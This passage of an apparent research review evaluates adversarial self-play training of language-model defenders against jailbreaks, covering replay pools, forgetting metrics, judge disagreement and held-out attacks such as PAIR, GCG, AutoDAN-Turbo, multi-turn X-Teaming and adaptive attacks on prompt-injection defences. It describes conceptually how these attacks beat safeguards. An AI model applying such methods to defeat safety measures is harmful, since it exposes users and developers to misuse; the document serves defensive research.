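How far this affects the comparison depends on whether the classifier labelled DACE's attacks as well as MAGIC's. It labelled MAGIC's afterwards because MAGIC's attacker doesn't name its strategy. *DACE* says in one place that it treated both methods identically, but elsewhere describes this labelling only for MAGIC. If DACE's figure relies on the cells its attacker named, mistaken names could account for part of its lead. The researchers also left out any MAGIC attack that fitted no cell. Assigning those attacks to the nearest cell could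 only have raised MAGIC's coverage, yet the researchers say that leaving them out can only understate DACE's lead.

The text of DACE's attacks was modestly more varied than that of MAGIC's. Self-BLEU, which is lower when texts share less wording, was 0.43 for DACE and 0.50 for MAGIC, while average embedding similarity was almost the same, at 0.326 and 0.331.

Given the similar entropies, a narrow range of strategies may not be the main cause of MAGIC's failure. At the end of training, its attacker spread its attacks over nearly as many cells as DACE's, yet it had become far less effective. Because the defender resisted almost every attack, the attacker may have had too few successes to learn from, and further updates may have weakened skills it already had. The grid may also be too coarse to reveal narrowing, since an attacker could write nearly the same role-play for every subject and still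 fill twelve cells.

DACE's attacks are more varied over the whole run than at any one time. Its final archive had an entropy of 4.30, equivalent to about 74 cells used equally. The attacker seems to move around the grid during training, and the attacks it finds accumulate in the archive.

The researchers also trained versions of DACE without some of its parts. The first two columns describe the archive at the end of training, and the last gives the attack success rate (ASR) against the defender on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts.

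| Version | Grid coverage | Entropy | Defender's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 4.32 | 6.8% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 2.49 | 15.0% |
| No warm-up for the attacker | 95.0% | 4.17 | 30.1% |

Removing the coverage reward greatly lowered the archive's entropy, to 2.49, which is about what an attacker would produce by using one style for all twelve categories of risk. The attacker in that version still had to choose a cell for every attack, so the grid alone doesn't prevent this. Adding the grid to MAGIC without the reward only lowered its defender's ASR from 19.8% to 19.3%.

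In the version without a warm-up, the archive covered almost the whole grid, but the defender did worse than the one trained with the narrow archive. The researchers say this attacker was weaker and more erratic. A defender seems to learn less from a wide range of weak attacks than from a narrow range of strong ones, although each version was run only once.

Qwen3Guard scored these defenders and had also supplied their training rewards. When WildGuard scored the full DACE defender and MAGIC's on the same prompts, the ASRs were still far apart, at 25.7% and 46.7%. With GPT-4o as the judge, they were 25.7% and 26.2%. The coverage reward clearly broadened the archive, but the estimate of how much safer it made the defender depends on the judge.

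## How can the defender be kept from forgetting?

DACE replays old attacks from its archive to prevent adversarial forgetting, in which a defender loses resistance to attacks it once withstood. A developer can keep old attacks in training by storing the prompts, the strategies behind them, or the models that wrote them.

### Defining forgetting

*DACE* measures forgetting by replaying old attacks. Let $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ be the attacks written at step $t_0$ that drew an unsafe response from the defender at that step. Let $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ be the probability that attack $x$ succeeds against the defender at step $t$. The forgetting statistic is the average rise in this probability:

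$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

The defender has forgotten if $F$ is above a small tolerance.

This definition misses most of what people mean by forgetting, because its baseline is the success rate of attacks that the defender was still failing to resist. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 80% of the time at step 100. Training cuts this to 5% by step 130, but the attacker then switches to other attacks, and the rate climbs back to 40% by step 300. The defender has lost 35 percentage points of resistance since step 130, yet $F(100,300)$ is $40-80=-40$ points, which counts as no forgetting. Comparing the final rate with the lowest rate reached in between would measure this loss.

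### Replaying failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* introduced Safety Self-Play in January 2026. The method keeps two pools of failures. If the defender's reward for a reply falls below a threshold, the attack goes into the defender's pool. If the attacker's reward is too low, the plain harmful request goes into the attacker's pool so the attacker can try it again later. Training mixes stored items with new ones.

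To choose what to replay, the program gives each stored item $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward for the item, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours bad failures, and the second favours items that the program has rarely replayed. This approach is known as upper confidence bound sampling.

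Suppose the defender's pool holds 1,000 attacks. The defender received a reward of 0.25 on one attack, which has never been replayed, and 0 on another, which has been replayed three times. With $c=0.5$, the attacks' scores are 2.06 and 1.66, so the milder failure ranks first. With $c=0.1$, the scores are 1.01 and 1.13, and the order reverses.

After a replay, the new reward replaces the old one, and the attack leaves the pool if the new reward reaches the threshold. A single good reply can therefore remove an attack that still works half the time.

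The paper's ablation tests the final defenders with outside attack methods, including PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt after seeing the target's replies. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, PAIR's ASR was 80.4% with no defence, 5.5% after self-play without replay, 4.5% with replay but without the scoring rule, and 2.4% with the full method. Self-play accounts for most of the reduction, and replay more than halves the remaining ASR.

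The results for other models are less consistent. The paper says the full method had the lowest ASR throughout, but the version without the scoring rule had a slightly lower ASR in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and attack. The paper also gives two figures, 5.1% and 10.1%, for what appears to be the same test of the Vicuna model.

These tests only suggest that replay reduces forgetting. They measure the defender once, at the end, and replay also gives it extra practice on difficult prompts. That practice could make it more robust even if it would have forgotten nothing without replay.

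### Estimating which attacks are still dangerous

DACE keeps a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$ for each stored attack. A new entry starts with one success, the one that put it in the pool. The estimated probability that the attack still works is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every probability is equally likely. The counts also determine a Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. An attack that succeeds in one of two trials has the same estimate, 0.5, as one that succeeds in ten of twenty, but its distribution is much wider.

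At the start of each round, the program multiplies both counts by 0.9, so old evidence loses weight as the defender changes. During the defender's turn, each training step uses 64 new attacks and 32 from the pool, and the defender writes four replies to each. Replaying an attack from the pool adds a success to its counts if any of the four replies is unsafe, and a failure if all four are safe. The program then deletes the entry if its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2.

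The table follows an entry that the defender resists on one replay in each of two rounds.

| | Successes | Failures | Total | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Stays |
| After one decay and a safe replay | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.49 | Stays |
| After another decay and safe replay | 0.81 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 0.38 | Deleted |

One appendix of *DACE* gives three failures as the minimum before an entry is deleted, but under the published rule two are enough, as the table shows and another appendix confirms. Two failures require eight safe replies in a row, so the rule is much more cautious than Safety Self-Play's. The next table gives the chance that each method deletes a new entry, assuming the defender doesn't change between replays and Safety Self-Play judges one reply per replay.

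| How often the attack still works | Safety Self-Play, after one replay | DACE, after two replays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 43% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% |

DACE rarely drops an attack that often works, but it may well drop one that works a tenth of the time. Age alone can't bring an entry below the 0.45 limit, because decay moves its estimate towards 0.5. But once the pool is full, a separate rule removes entries to make room, possibly including old ones that the program never replayed.

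To choose the 32 replays, the program draws a random value from each entry's Beta distribution and takes the entries with the highest values. This method, called Thompson sampling, should favour attacks that are either known to be dangerous or poorly tested. In a pool of up to 4,000 entries, however, only extremely high draws are selected, and wide distributions produce more of them. A new entry has a 2.0% chance of drawing above 0.99, while one with nine successes and one failure has a 0.5% chance. When the pool is large, the method therefore favours poorly tested attacks over some that are known to be dangerous.

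The pool may also mishandle over-refusal. An attack can enter the pool by making the defender refuse a harmless request, but the published procedure records a later success only if a reply is "unsafe", which a refusal normally isn't. Taken literally, the procedure would delete such an attack after two replays even if the defender refused every time.

### Did DACE's pool prevent forgetting?

*DACE* tests directly for forgetting by replaying archived attacks against the final defender from the same run, using 4,000 attacks from around each of three training steps. The table gives the resulting ASRs.

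| Version | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| No replay pool | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| No coverage reward | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

Attacks from step 100 only had to beat an early defender, so a defender that kept improving should resist them more easily than later attacks. Both versions with a pool show this pattern. Without the pool, the oldest attacks work best, most likely because the defender has forgotten how to resist them.

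The test doesn't establish that the defender without a pool forgot the early attacks, because it gives only the final ASR, and the paper defines forgetting as a rise in ASR. That defender may never have learned to resist some of those attacks before its attacker moved on to others. Testing the same attacks against defenders from the middle of the run would help show which happened. Each version also faced attacks from its own attacker, and the researchers trained each version only once. Part of the gap between the versions isn't due to the age of the attacks, since the version without a pool was also 4.6 points worse on the newest ones.

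The improvement probably comes from more than memorising the replayed prompts. After step 100 the defender had about 105 training steps left, enough for roughly 3,400 replays spread over the whole pool. That is too few to cover all 4,000 early attacks, so some of the resistance must have carried over from one prompt to another or survived from earlier training.

The pool's average estimate stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7 during training, which the researchers take as a sign that replays kept confirming old attacks as dangerous. But new entries start at 0.67, and an entry that is never replayed stays above 0.6 for six rounds, so the average could have stayed in that range even if few replays succeeded.

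Replay seems to help much more on outside tests when the stored attacks are varied. Adding a pool to MAGIC, without DACE's strategy grid or coverage reward, lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts from 19.8% to 17.8%. Three ordinary MAGIC runs ranged from 18.1% to 21.2%, so that difference could be chance. Removing the pool from full DACE had a larger effect, raising the ASR from 6.8% to 16.0%.

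The defender without a pool was also less useful. It answered 90.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.0% for full DACE, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.5%, versus 36.0% for full DACE. Using the pool requires generating 50% more replies during the defender's turns, or 25% more over a whole round.

### Storing strategies

A stored strategy tests the defender more broadly than a stored prompt, because it can produce new attacks on other requests, while the prompt covers only one wording of one request. The defender therefore has to learn to resist the strategy and can't rely on recognising the text.

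Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, stored each attack with the strategy behind it. They first had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. A 32-billion-parameter attacker applied these to harmful requests, and the program recorded the strategy, prompt, response and goal in a buffer of successes or a buffer of failures. The attacker then explained why each failed attempt had not worked and proposed a revised strategy with a new prompt. The records of failed attempts grew as it retried, and it trained on its successes.

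The defender trains on the successful prompts, paired with refusals written by another model, and on 20,000 ordinary conversations. It never sees the strategies. To reduce forgetting, each round retrains the original defender instead of continuing from the latest one. Old and new attacks are then in the same training data, so learning the new ones can't erase an earlier stage of training. This works only if the success buffer keeps attacks from every round, and the published algorithm has no step that empties it. The drawback is that every round repeats the earlier training on a growing collection of attacks.

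In the first round, fictional scenarios and role-play made up about 25% of the strategies that beat the defender. Against the retrained defender, they made up less than 5%, while abstract technical language and indirect questions became the most common. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defender had learned to resist role-play. That is plausible, but role-play's share of the successes could also have fallen because the attacker used it less or because other styles had started to work better.

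They also tested the defender on six kinds of attack it had already faced and found that it had improved, which is a partial check for forgetting. But the experiment had only two rounds, so only one retraining could have caused forgetting. This is little evidence of how well the defender would retain what it learned if the method ran indefinitely, as intended.

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to models that take both images and text. Its method, CEMMA, leaves the image unchanged and has a language model rewrite the text. One operation transfers the framing of a successful prompt to a failed one. Another compares a success with a failure of the same type and applies the difference to a third prompt. The archive contains only finished attacks, with no separate entries for strategies, so strategies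 carry over through these rewrites.

CEMMA archives successful attacks over three generations, and after each one the defender trains on a mixture of archived attacks and harmless conversations. Shi and colleagues compared this method with training on a fixed dataset. For the LLaVA model, the attack success rate on one family of attacks used in training was 88.9% before training, 50.0% with the fixed dataset and 10.0% with CEMMA. On a separate set of unsafe conversations, the rates were 66.7%, 39.5% and 34.2%.

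Some of these percentages seem to be based on only about ten prompts. They also measure only the final defender, so they can't show whether it lost any resistance during training. The comparison supports training on evolving attacks, but any reduction in forgetting is inferred.

Attackers can forget too. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARWIN* that an attacker whose skills exist only in its weights may lose previously effective strategies as it learns new ones. This might help explain why MAGIC's attacker became weaker late in training, although nobody has tested that explanation. DARWIN avoids the problem by keeping an explicit pool of strategies outside the model.

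It uses the pool to train a guard, a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot. Qi and colleagues tested guards from several stages of training against attackers from other stages, and the later guards were better at resisting earlier attackers. This is direct evidence that the guards kept their resistance, but showing how much the pool contributed would require a comparison with a guard trained without the old strategies.

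### Storing opponents

Ma and colleagues store the models themselves in growing populations of attackers and defenders. Much as in policy-space response oracles, each new model trains against a mixture of stored opponents, and the results between stored models determine the mixture for the next round. The training also rewards differences in meaning to discourage new models from copying old ones.

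Keeping an old attacker gives the defender more varied training than keeping a list of its prompts, because the attacker can write new attacks for any seed. If the attacker has a 20% probability in the current mixture, a new defender faces it in about 2,000 of every 10,000 exchanges. But an attacker that does badly against all the stored defenders may get a probability of zero. The next defender then doesn't train against it and could lose its resistance to that attacker's attacks.

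The table can reveal forgetting because every new defender faces every stored attacker, including those it didn't train against. An attacker whose style the defender has forgotten will have a high ASR, and the next set of probabilities can then bring that attacker back. The table could also measure forgetting directly, by comparing how successive defenders do against the same old attacker, but Ma and colleagues use it mainly to set the probabilities and estimate exploitability.

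Keeping whole models requires a lot of storage and testing. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB at the usual precision, while 4,000 stored prompts take up only a few megabytes. Ten models on each side make 100 pairings to test, and adding one more to each side adds another 21. Small adapters on a shared base model would reduce the storage but not the number of tests.

The method's final output is a mixture of defenders, so a developer who releases only the latest one would still need to check how it performs against every stored attacker.

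## Do the defenders withstand attackers they never met?

Attackers stored during a defender's own training can show what it has forgotten, but not what it never learned. Finding that out takes a held-out attacker, and some held-out attackers are much more demanding than others. From weakest to strongest, a researcher can:

1. Send the defender attack prompts that someone saved earlier.
2. Run an automated method that queries the finished defender and uses its replies to improve each prompt.
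3. Use an attacker from another training run, which has learned from thousands of exchanges with a different defender.
4. Freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

The order of the middle two tests is debatable, because one uses an attacker that adapts to the defender but has little training, and the other uses an attacker that was trained against a different defender. The attacker in the fourth test has both advantages, and this test comes closest to measuring exploitability, which depends on the best possible opponent. Most published results come from the first two tests. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model unless stated otherwise.

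### From stored prompts to live attacks

HarmBench allows a comparison of the first two tests. Its stored attacks come from running jailbreak methods against a range of open models and saving the prompts. The AdvGame team tried these prompts on several defenders, then ran three methods directly on the same defenders:

- PAIR has a language model rewrite a prompt repeatedly, using the target's reply to each attempt.
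- TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once and drops the unpromising ones.
- GCG uses the target's weights to search for a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the request.

The table gives the ASRs.

| Defender | Stored attacks | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
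| AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's defender strongly resists the two methods that write readable prompts. Self-RedTeam's defender roughly halves the ASR of stored attacks but cuts that of PAIR, which writes its prompts live, by only 17%. A change of judge may account for part of the difference, since GPT-4o judged the stored attacks, whereas HarmBench's software normally uses its own classifier.

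GCG is the exception for AdvGame, whose defender does slightly worse against it than Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame deliberately trains only against readable attacks, arguing that a separate filter can catch unreadable strings by their high perplexity. This argument is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers. The filter helps less with a downloaded model, because whoever runs it has the weights GCG needs and can leave out the filter.

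None of these attack tests includes harmless requests, so a defender that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. AdvGame's GRPO version on Llama had the lowest ASR of the three AdvGame versions under PAIR, TAP and GCG, but it also answered fewer than half of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests. The Qwen defenders' results don't seem to come from blanket refusal. On the same kind of harmless request, AdvGame's Qwen defender answered 94.4%, MAGIC's 96.8% and DACE's 99.4%.

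### Five methods on the same defenders

Wen and colleagues ran a wider set of live attacks on HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. They added AutoDAN, which generates variations on handwritten jailbreaks and keeps the most promising, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses language models to discover strategies by trial and error and store them for reuse. *DACE* later tested its own defender the same way and copied the other results from Wen and colleagues.

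| Attack | Untrained model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |

All three co-training methods helped against every attack. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the last row matters most. In that row, the best defender reduced the ASR from 75.0% to 42.8%. In DACE's own training grid, no attacker exceeded 3.44% against a defender from the same round. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AutoDAN-Turbo makes many attempts and the judges may differ. Still, the in-training figure is plainly a poor guide to what a determined outsider could do.

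DACE has a clear lead over MAGIC under only two of the five attack methods. The percentages are consistent with a test of 320 requests. If so, DACE's defender failed on 38 fewer requests than MAGIC's under AutoDAN-Turbo and 24 fewer under PAIR. For the other three methods, the gap is between 3 and 7 requests, which could easily be chance.

Other models did better with DACE. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, ASR fell from 79.1% to 22.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 59.7% to 22.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

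Wen and colleagues' comparison also includes two defences that need no training. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, while Self-Eval has the model check its own response for harm. MAGIC beat both against every attack on the 7-billion-parameter model. Self-RedTeam beat them less consistently, since SmoothLLM had slightly lower ASRs under GCG and PAIR. Self-Eval raised AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR from 75.0% to 89.1%.

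#### How new were the attacks?

An attack method that was absent from training can still produce prompts like those the defender trained on. *DACE* suggests that its defender improved most against AutoDAN-Turbo, TAP and PAIR because these methods combine strategies much as its own attacker did late in training, so the defender had already practised on similar prompts. MAGIC's attacker began by imitating 20 styles of rewriting, including role-play and persuasion, which the live methods may also use. The results are therefore good evidence that the defenders can handle new prompts in familiar styles, but weaker evidence that they can handle new styles.

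The GCG results complicate this explanation. GCG's strings look nothing like the rewrites in training, yet MAGIC and DACE cut its ASR by about three quarters, a larger proportional drop than for any other attack in the table. One likely reason is that GCG leaves the harmful request undisguised and adds the string after it, so a defender that has learned to refuse plain requests more reliably would have an advantage even if it has learned nothing about the strings.

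#### Self-RedTeam's own tests

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam against the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. PAIR's attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, and AutoDAN's fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. They conclude that self-play teaches general patterns of defence, not just defences against particular attack formats.

Two rival teams found smaller gains against PAIR than Self-RedTeam's developers, Liu and colleagues, did. The relative reduction was 39% in Liu and colleagues' test, 28% in Wen and colleagues' and 17% in the AdvGame team's. Both rival teams used weights that Liu and colleagues had released, which may not be the exact models in the latest version of the paper. The results for AutoDAN agree much more closely, with reductions of 39% and 37%.

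The improvement also varies with model size. On the 3-billion-parameter model, AutoDAN's attack success rate fell only from 51.8% to 45.2%, while PAIR's fell by half. Testing a defender against a single live attack method can therefore be misleading.

### Conversations over several turns

The defenders do much worse when an attack unfolds over a conversation. X-Teaming runs such attacks with several language-model agents. Some plan how to approach a harmful goal gradually, and another carries out the plan and adapts it to the target's replies. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o to plan and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to conduct the conversation.

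Wen and colleagues applied X-Teaming to harmful requests from HarmBench, with ten plans per request, and *DACE* repeated the test on 158 requests. An attack counts as successful if any of the ten plans works.

| Defender | Requests with a successful attack | Plans that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 94.9% | 50.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% |
| DACE | 79.1% | 37.5% |

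Even DACE's defender failed on about 125 of the 158 requests. An attacker with ten attempts is likely to succeed at least once, so the last column is the more sensitive measure. By that measure, Self-RedTeam provided almost no benefit.

The two columns together also show that DACE's defender withstood all ten plans on more requests than the untrained model did, but the requests that remained vulnerable were nearly as easy to exploit as before. If every plan had an independent 37.5% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work on 99% of requests. The actual figure is 79.1%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain requests. Among requests where at least one plan worked, an average of about 4.7 plans worked against DACE's defender, compared with 5.3 against the untrained model.

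Liu and colleagues found a similar result in their own test, where X-Teaming's ASR fell from 88% to 80%. All six of their X-Teaming figures, across three model sizes, are even whole percentages, as they would be if the test used 50 requests. In that case, the drop is four requests and could be due to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 88% to 62%.

An obvious explanation is that the defenders lack practice with multi-turn attacks. Self-RedTeam and DACE train on single prompts, and the risk categories and styles in DACE's grid don't describe how a conversation develops. An attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look acceptable, so a defender that has learned to spot a single suspicious prompt may miss it.

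Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to conversations by changing the attacker's instructions so that it took earlier replies into account, but they gave it no additional conversations to imitate. MAGIC's defender still did worse than DACE's, so a small change to the instructions is evidently not enough, though it is unclear how much conversational practice the tested defender received.

Extra turns help a trained attacker too. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to write single prompts, then continued its training in conversations of up to five turns. Its attack success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench rose from 79.5% to 91.0%, though some of that gain may come from the additional training rather than the extra turns. The defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared with other methods had trained against single-prompt attackers.

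### Attackers from other training runs

AdvGame reports one test of the third kind, running its trained attacker against Self-RedTeam's defender. The attacker wrote ten prompts per request and succeeded if any of them worked. Its attack success rate was 55.6% against the untrained model and 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender. Self-play therefore helped against an attacker trained with a different method, but reduced its success rate by only about a quarter.

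Against AdvGame's own defender, the same attacker reached only 11.3%. That figure says little about unfamiliar opponents, because the two had trained together.

Other teams have run smaller or easier tests. La Malfa and colleagues' separate-adapter attacker succeeded on 18% of requests against Self-RedTeam's defender, and DACE's attacker succeeded on 16.3% against MAGIC's. Both attackers sent one prompt per request. Their results can't be compared fairly with AutoDAN-Turbo's higher rates, because AutoDAN-Turbo searches for a prompt that works and was tested on different requests.

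MAGIC's trained attackers did worse than an untrained model against DACE's defender. In the same *DACE* test, ASR was 10.3% for the untrained model, 6.8% for a MAGIC attacker trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 4.0% for the one that also had the warm-up, at step 150. The likely reason is that the two methods train their attackers in similar ways, on seeds from the same collection and starting from related models, so a defender from one run has already trained against attacks somewhat like those from the other. General weakness can't explain the order, because both trained attackers beat the untrained model against all four outside targets. Attackers with an entirely different origin would make this kind of test more informative.

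### Why the scores can't be pooled

The published figures can't be used to rank all the defenders in a single table. Five groups have measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, and four of them also tested Self-RedTeam's defender. All five used some version of a test suite from the research institute Ai2.

| Study, named by its method | Judge or test set-up | Untrained model | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
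|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 86.4% | 48.9% | 43% |
| Separate adapters | Ai2's suite | 89.7% | 72.6% | 19% |
| AdvGRPO | Ai2's suite, with recommended classifiers | 85.9% | Not tested | – |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 37% |
| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 41.1% | 41% |

The judge probably explains most of the variation in the untrained model's score. The two groups that replaced the suite's usual judge both got about 70%, and the other three got between 86% and 90%. AdvGame also had its judge check for harmfulness instead of a failure to refuse. A reply that neither refuses nor helps would count as a success for the attacker if the judge checks for a failure to refuse, but not if it checks for harmfulness.

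Self-RedTeam's score ranges from 41.1% to 72.6%. The choice of judge can't explain this range, since the two highest figures both come from groups that apparently kept the usual judge. The relative reduction is more consistent, at around 40% in three of the four studies, but in the fourth it was less than half that. Nobody seems to have traced the cause.

Copying a score from one study into another can therefore suggest an improvement that nobody measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their own baseline of 85.9% with the AdvGame team's figure of 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. In their table, self-play appears to cut the ASR by 52%, but the reduction in the original test was 41%.

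The success rates of live attacks also vary between papers. PAIR's attack success rate against the untrained model was 30.5% in Liu and colleagues' test, about 45% in tests by the AdvGame team and by Wen and colleagues, and 80.4% in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. PAIR's strength depends on which model rewrites the prompts, how many attempts it gets and what judges the result.

#### When judges disagree only about trained defenders

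A shared baseline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. MAGIC's and DACE's evaluations each include HarmBench's plain harmful requests twice, once with Qwen3Guard as the judge and once with GPT-4o. Converted to counts out of 320, the harmful responses were:

| Defender | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80 | 82 |
| Self-RedTeam | 15 | 62 |
| MAGIC | 6 | 43 |
| DACE | 3 | 39 |

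The two judges' rates of harmful responses to plain requests are almost identical for the untrained model but differ by a factor of 13 for DACE's defender. DACE eliminated 96% of these responses according to one judge and about half according to the other.

DACE and MAGIC used Qwen3Guard for their training rewards, so their defenders may have learned to write responses that this judge accepts and GPT-4o doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and shows a fourfold difference. Training might replace openly harmful answers with borderline ones, on which judges disagree more. The two tests also ran on different software, so the judges may not have scored the same responses. Human labels for a few hundred of the disputed responses would settle much of this.

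Both judges rank the four models in the same order, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gains. Comparisons within a single table are more reliable than comparisons across tables, because every defender in a table faces the same attacks and the same judge.

### The attacker moves second

Even consistent scores could overstate how well a defence withstands new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

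The title refers to the order of events after a model's release. The developer has to finalize the model's weights first, and an attacker can then study that model for as long as it likes. Within a single exchange the order is reversed, because the defender reads the prompt before replying.

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as one loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how well they work, selects the best and updates its way of proposing new ones. They used four versions of the loop:

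- gradient methods, which use the model's weights, as GCG does
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model suggests attacks and GRPO updates its weights
- a genetic search, in which a language model suggests changes to promising prompts
- an online contest with more than 500 human participants

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep a model focused on the user's task when it reads untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the contest found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

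A third defence, RPO, is closer to adversarial training because it optimises a protective instruction against a collection of jailbreaks, including newly generated ones. The reinforcement learning attack still reached an ASR of 98% on HarmBench, and the gradient attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked with and without these defences, so the protective instructions had blocked particular prompts without making the models more robust.

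Their criticism applies to most tests of co-trained defenders. They consider the first two tests in the ranking inadequate: fixed collections of old prompts, and general-purpose methods such as GCG and TAP run with small budgets and no adaptation to the defence. They also consider expert humans better than current automated methods at finding jailbreaks, but the main tests of AdvGame, MAGIC, DACE and Self-RedTeam include no live human attackers.

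#### Does the criticism carry over?

Co-trained defenders might hold up better than the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Three of those defences train models on adversarial examples, but the examples came from fixed rules and optimisation procedures. A co-trained defender has already faced a language model that was learning to beat it, and one of the four attacks that Nasr and colleagues used was of this kind.

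But the attacker model may have been weak by the end of training. MAGIC's attacker became weaker than an untrained model, and several other attackers settled on a few styles of attack. Co-training also keeps changing the defender, so the attacker has little time to adapt to any one version, while attackers after release have longer because the defender no longer changes.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, to find out whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a day of computation on a GPU cluster can break it. One could object that this standard is unrealistic, and a developer may reasonably also care how much computation an attack takes. By their account, GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a string of 20 tokens. A company could notice that many queries to its own service,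 but not to a downloaded copy of the model. A defence that only makes attacks take more computation has some value against casual misuse, but it isn't robust, and an ASR measured with a small attack budget can't distinguish it from one that is.

### Training a new attacker on the finished defender

The fourth test applies this reasoning to a co-trained model, and researchers have already run it on other defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) evaluates two forms of consistency training, which teach a model to treat a prompt containing an attack much as it would a clean one. For each target model, the researchers used GRPO to train a separate prompt-injection attacker while keeping the target frozen. They measured the attacker's success against an undefended version of the target and two defended versions.

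After training, the attacker made eight attempts on each of 108 new examples and 100 it had seen in training. The researchers regard the familiar examples as the harder test. A real attacker usually has a particular goal and can practise achieving it, so testing only new examples could underestimate the danger.

No published study appears to have run this test on a defender co-trained against jailbreaks. The closest precedent is in Go, where newly trained adversaries beat every defended program that Tseng and colleagues tested, including one trained in repeated rounds against new adversaries.

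Prompt injection is a closer but less controlled case. OpenAI used predecessors of GPT-Red to train each of its main models from GPT-5.2 onwards. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red still found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Training with one generation of attackers evidently didn't protect those models from the next. But GPT-Red had far more training and could query its target repeatedly, so this doesn't show how much protection the earlier training gave.

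*CoER* (2026), another co-training method for prompt injection, trains its defender against both current and past attackers. In a final stage, stored attackers expose the defender's remaining weaknesses, and it learns from verified examples of how to handle them. This is a sensible way to repair a defender, but that stage can't replace an independent test because the attackers come from the same training run.

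#### What the test would measure

A new attacker's ASR is a lower bound on the defender's vulnerability, since a stronger attacker might succeed more often. The gap between this ASR and the original training partner's shows how far the pair was from equilibrium. If the partner succeeds on 3% of requests and a new attacker under the same rules succeeds on 30%, the partner could have gained at least 27 percentage points by changing its strategy.

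A low result would be harder to interpret, because a new attacker could stay weak for lack of useful feedback even if the defender has a serious flaw. Suppose the attacker learns by comparing prompts in groups of four, as MAGIC's does, and each prompt has a 1% chance of success. Every attack would fail in about 96% of groups, and the attacker would learn nothing from those groups unless the reward included something besides success.

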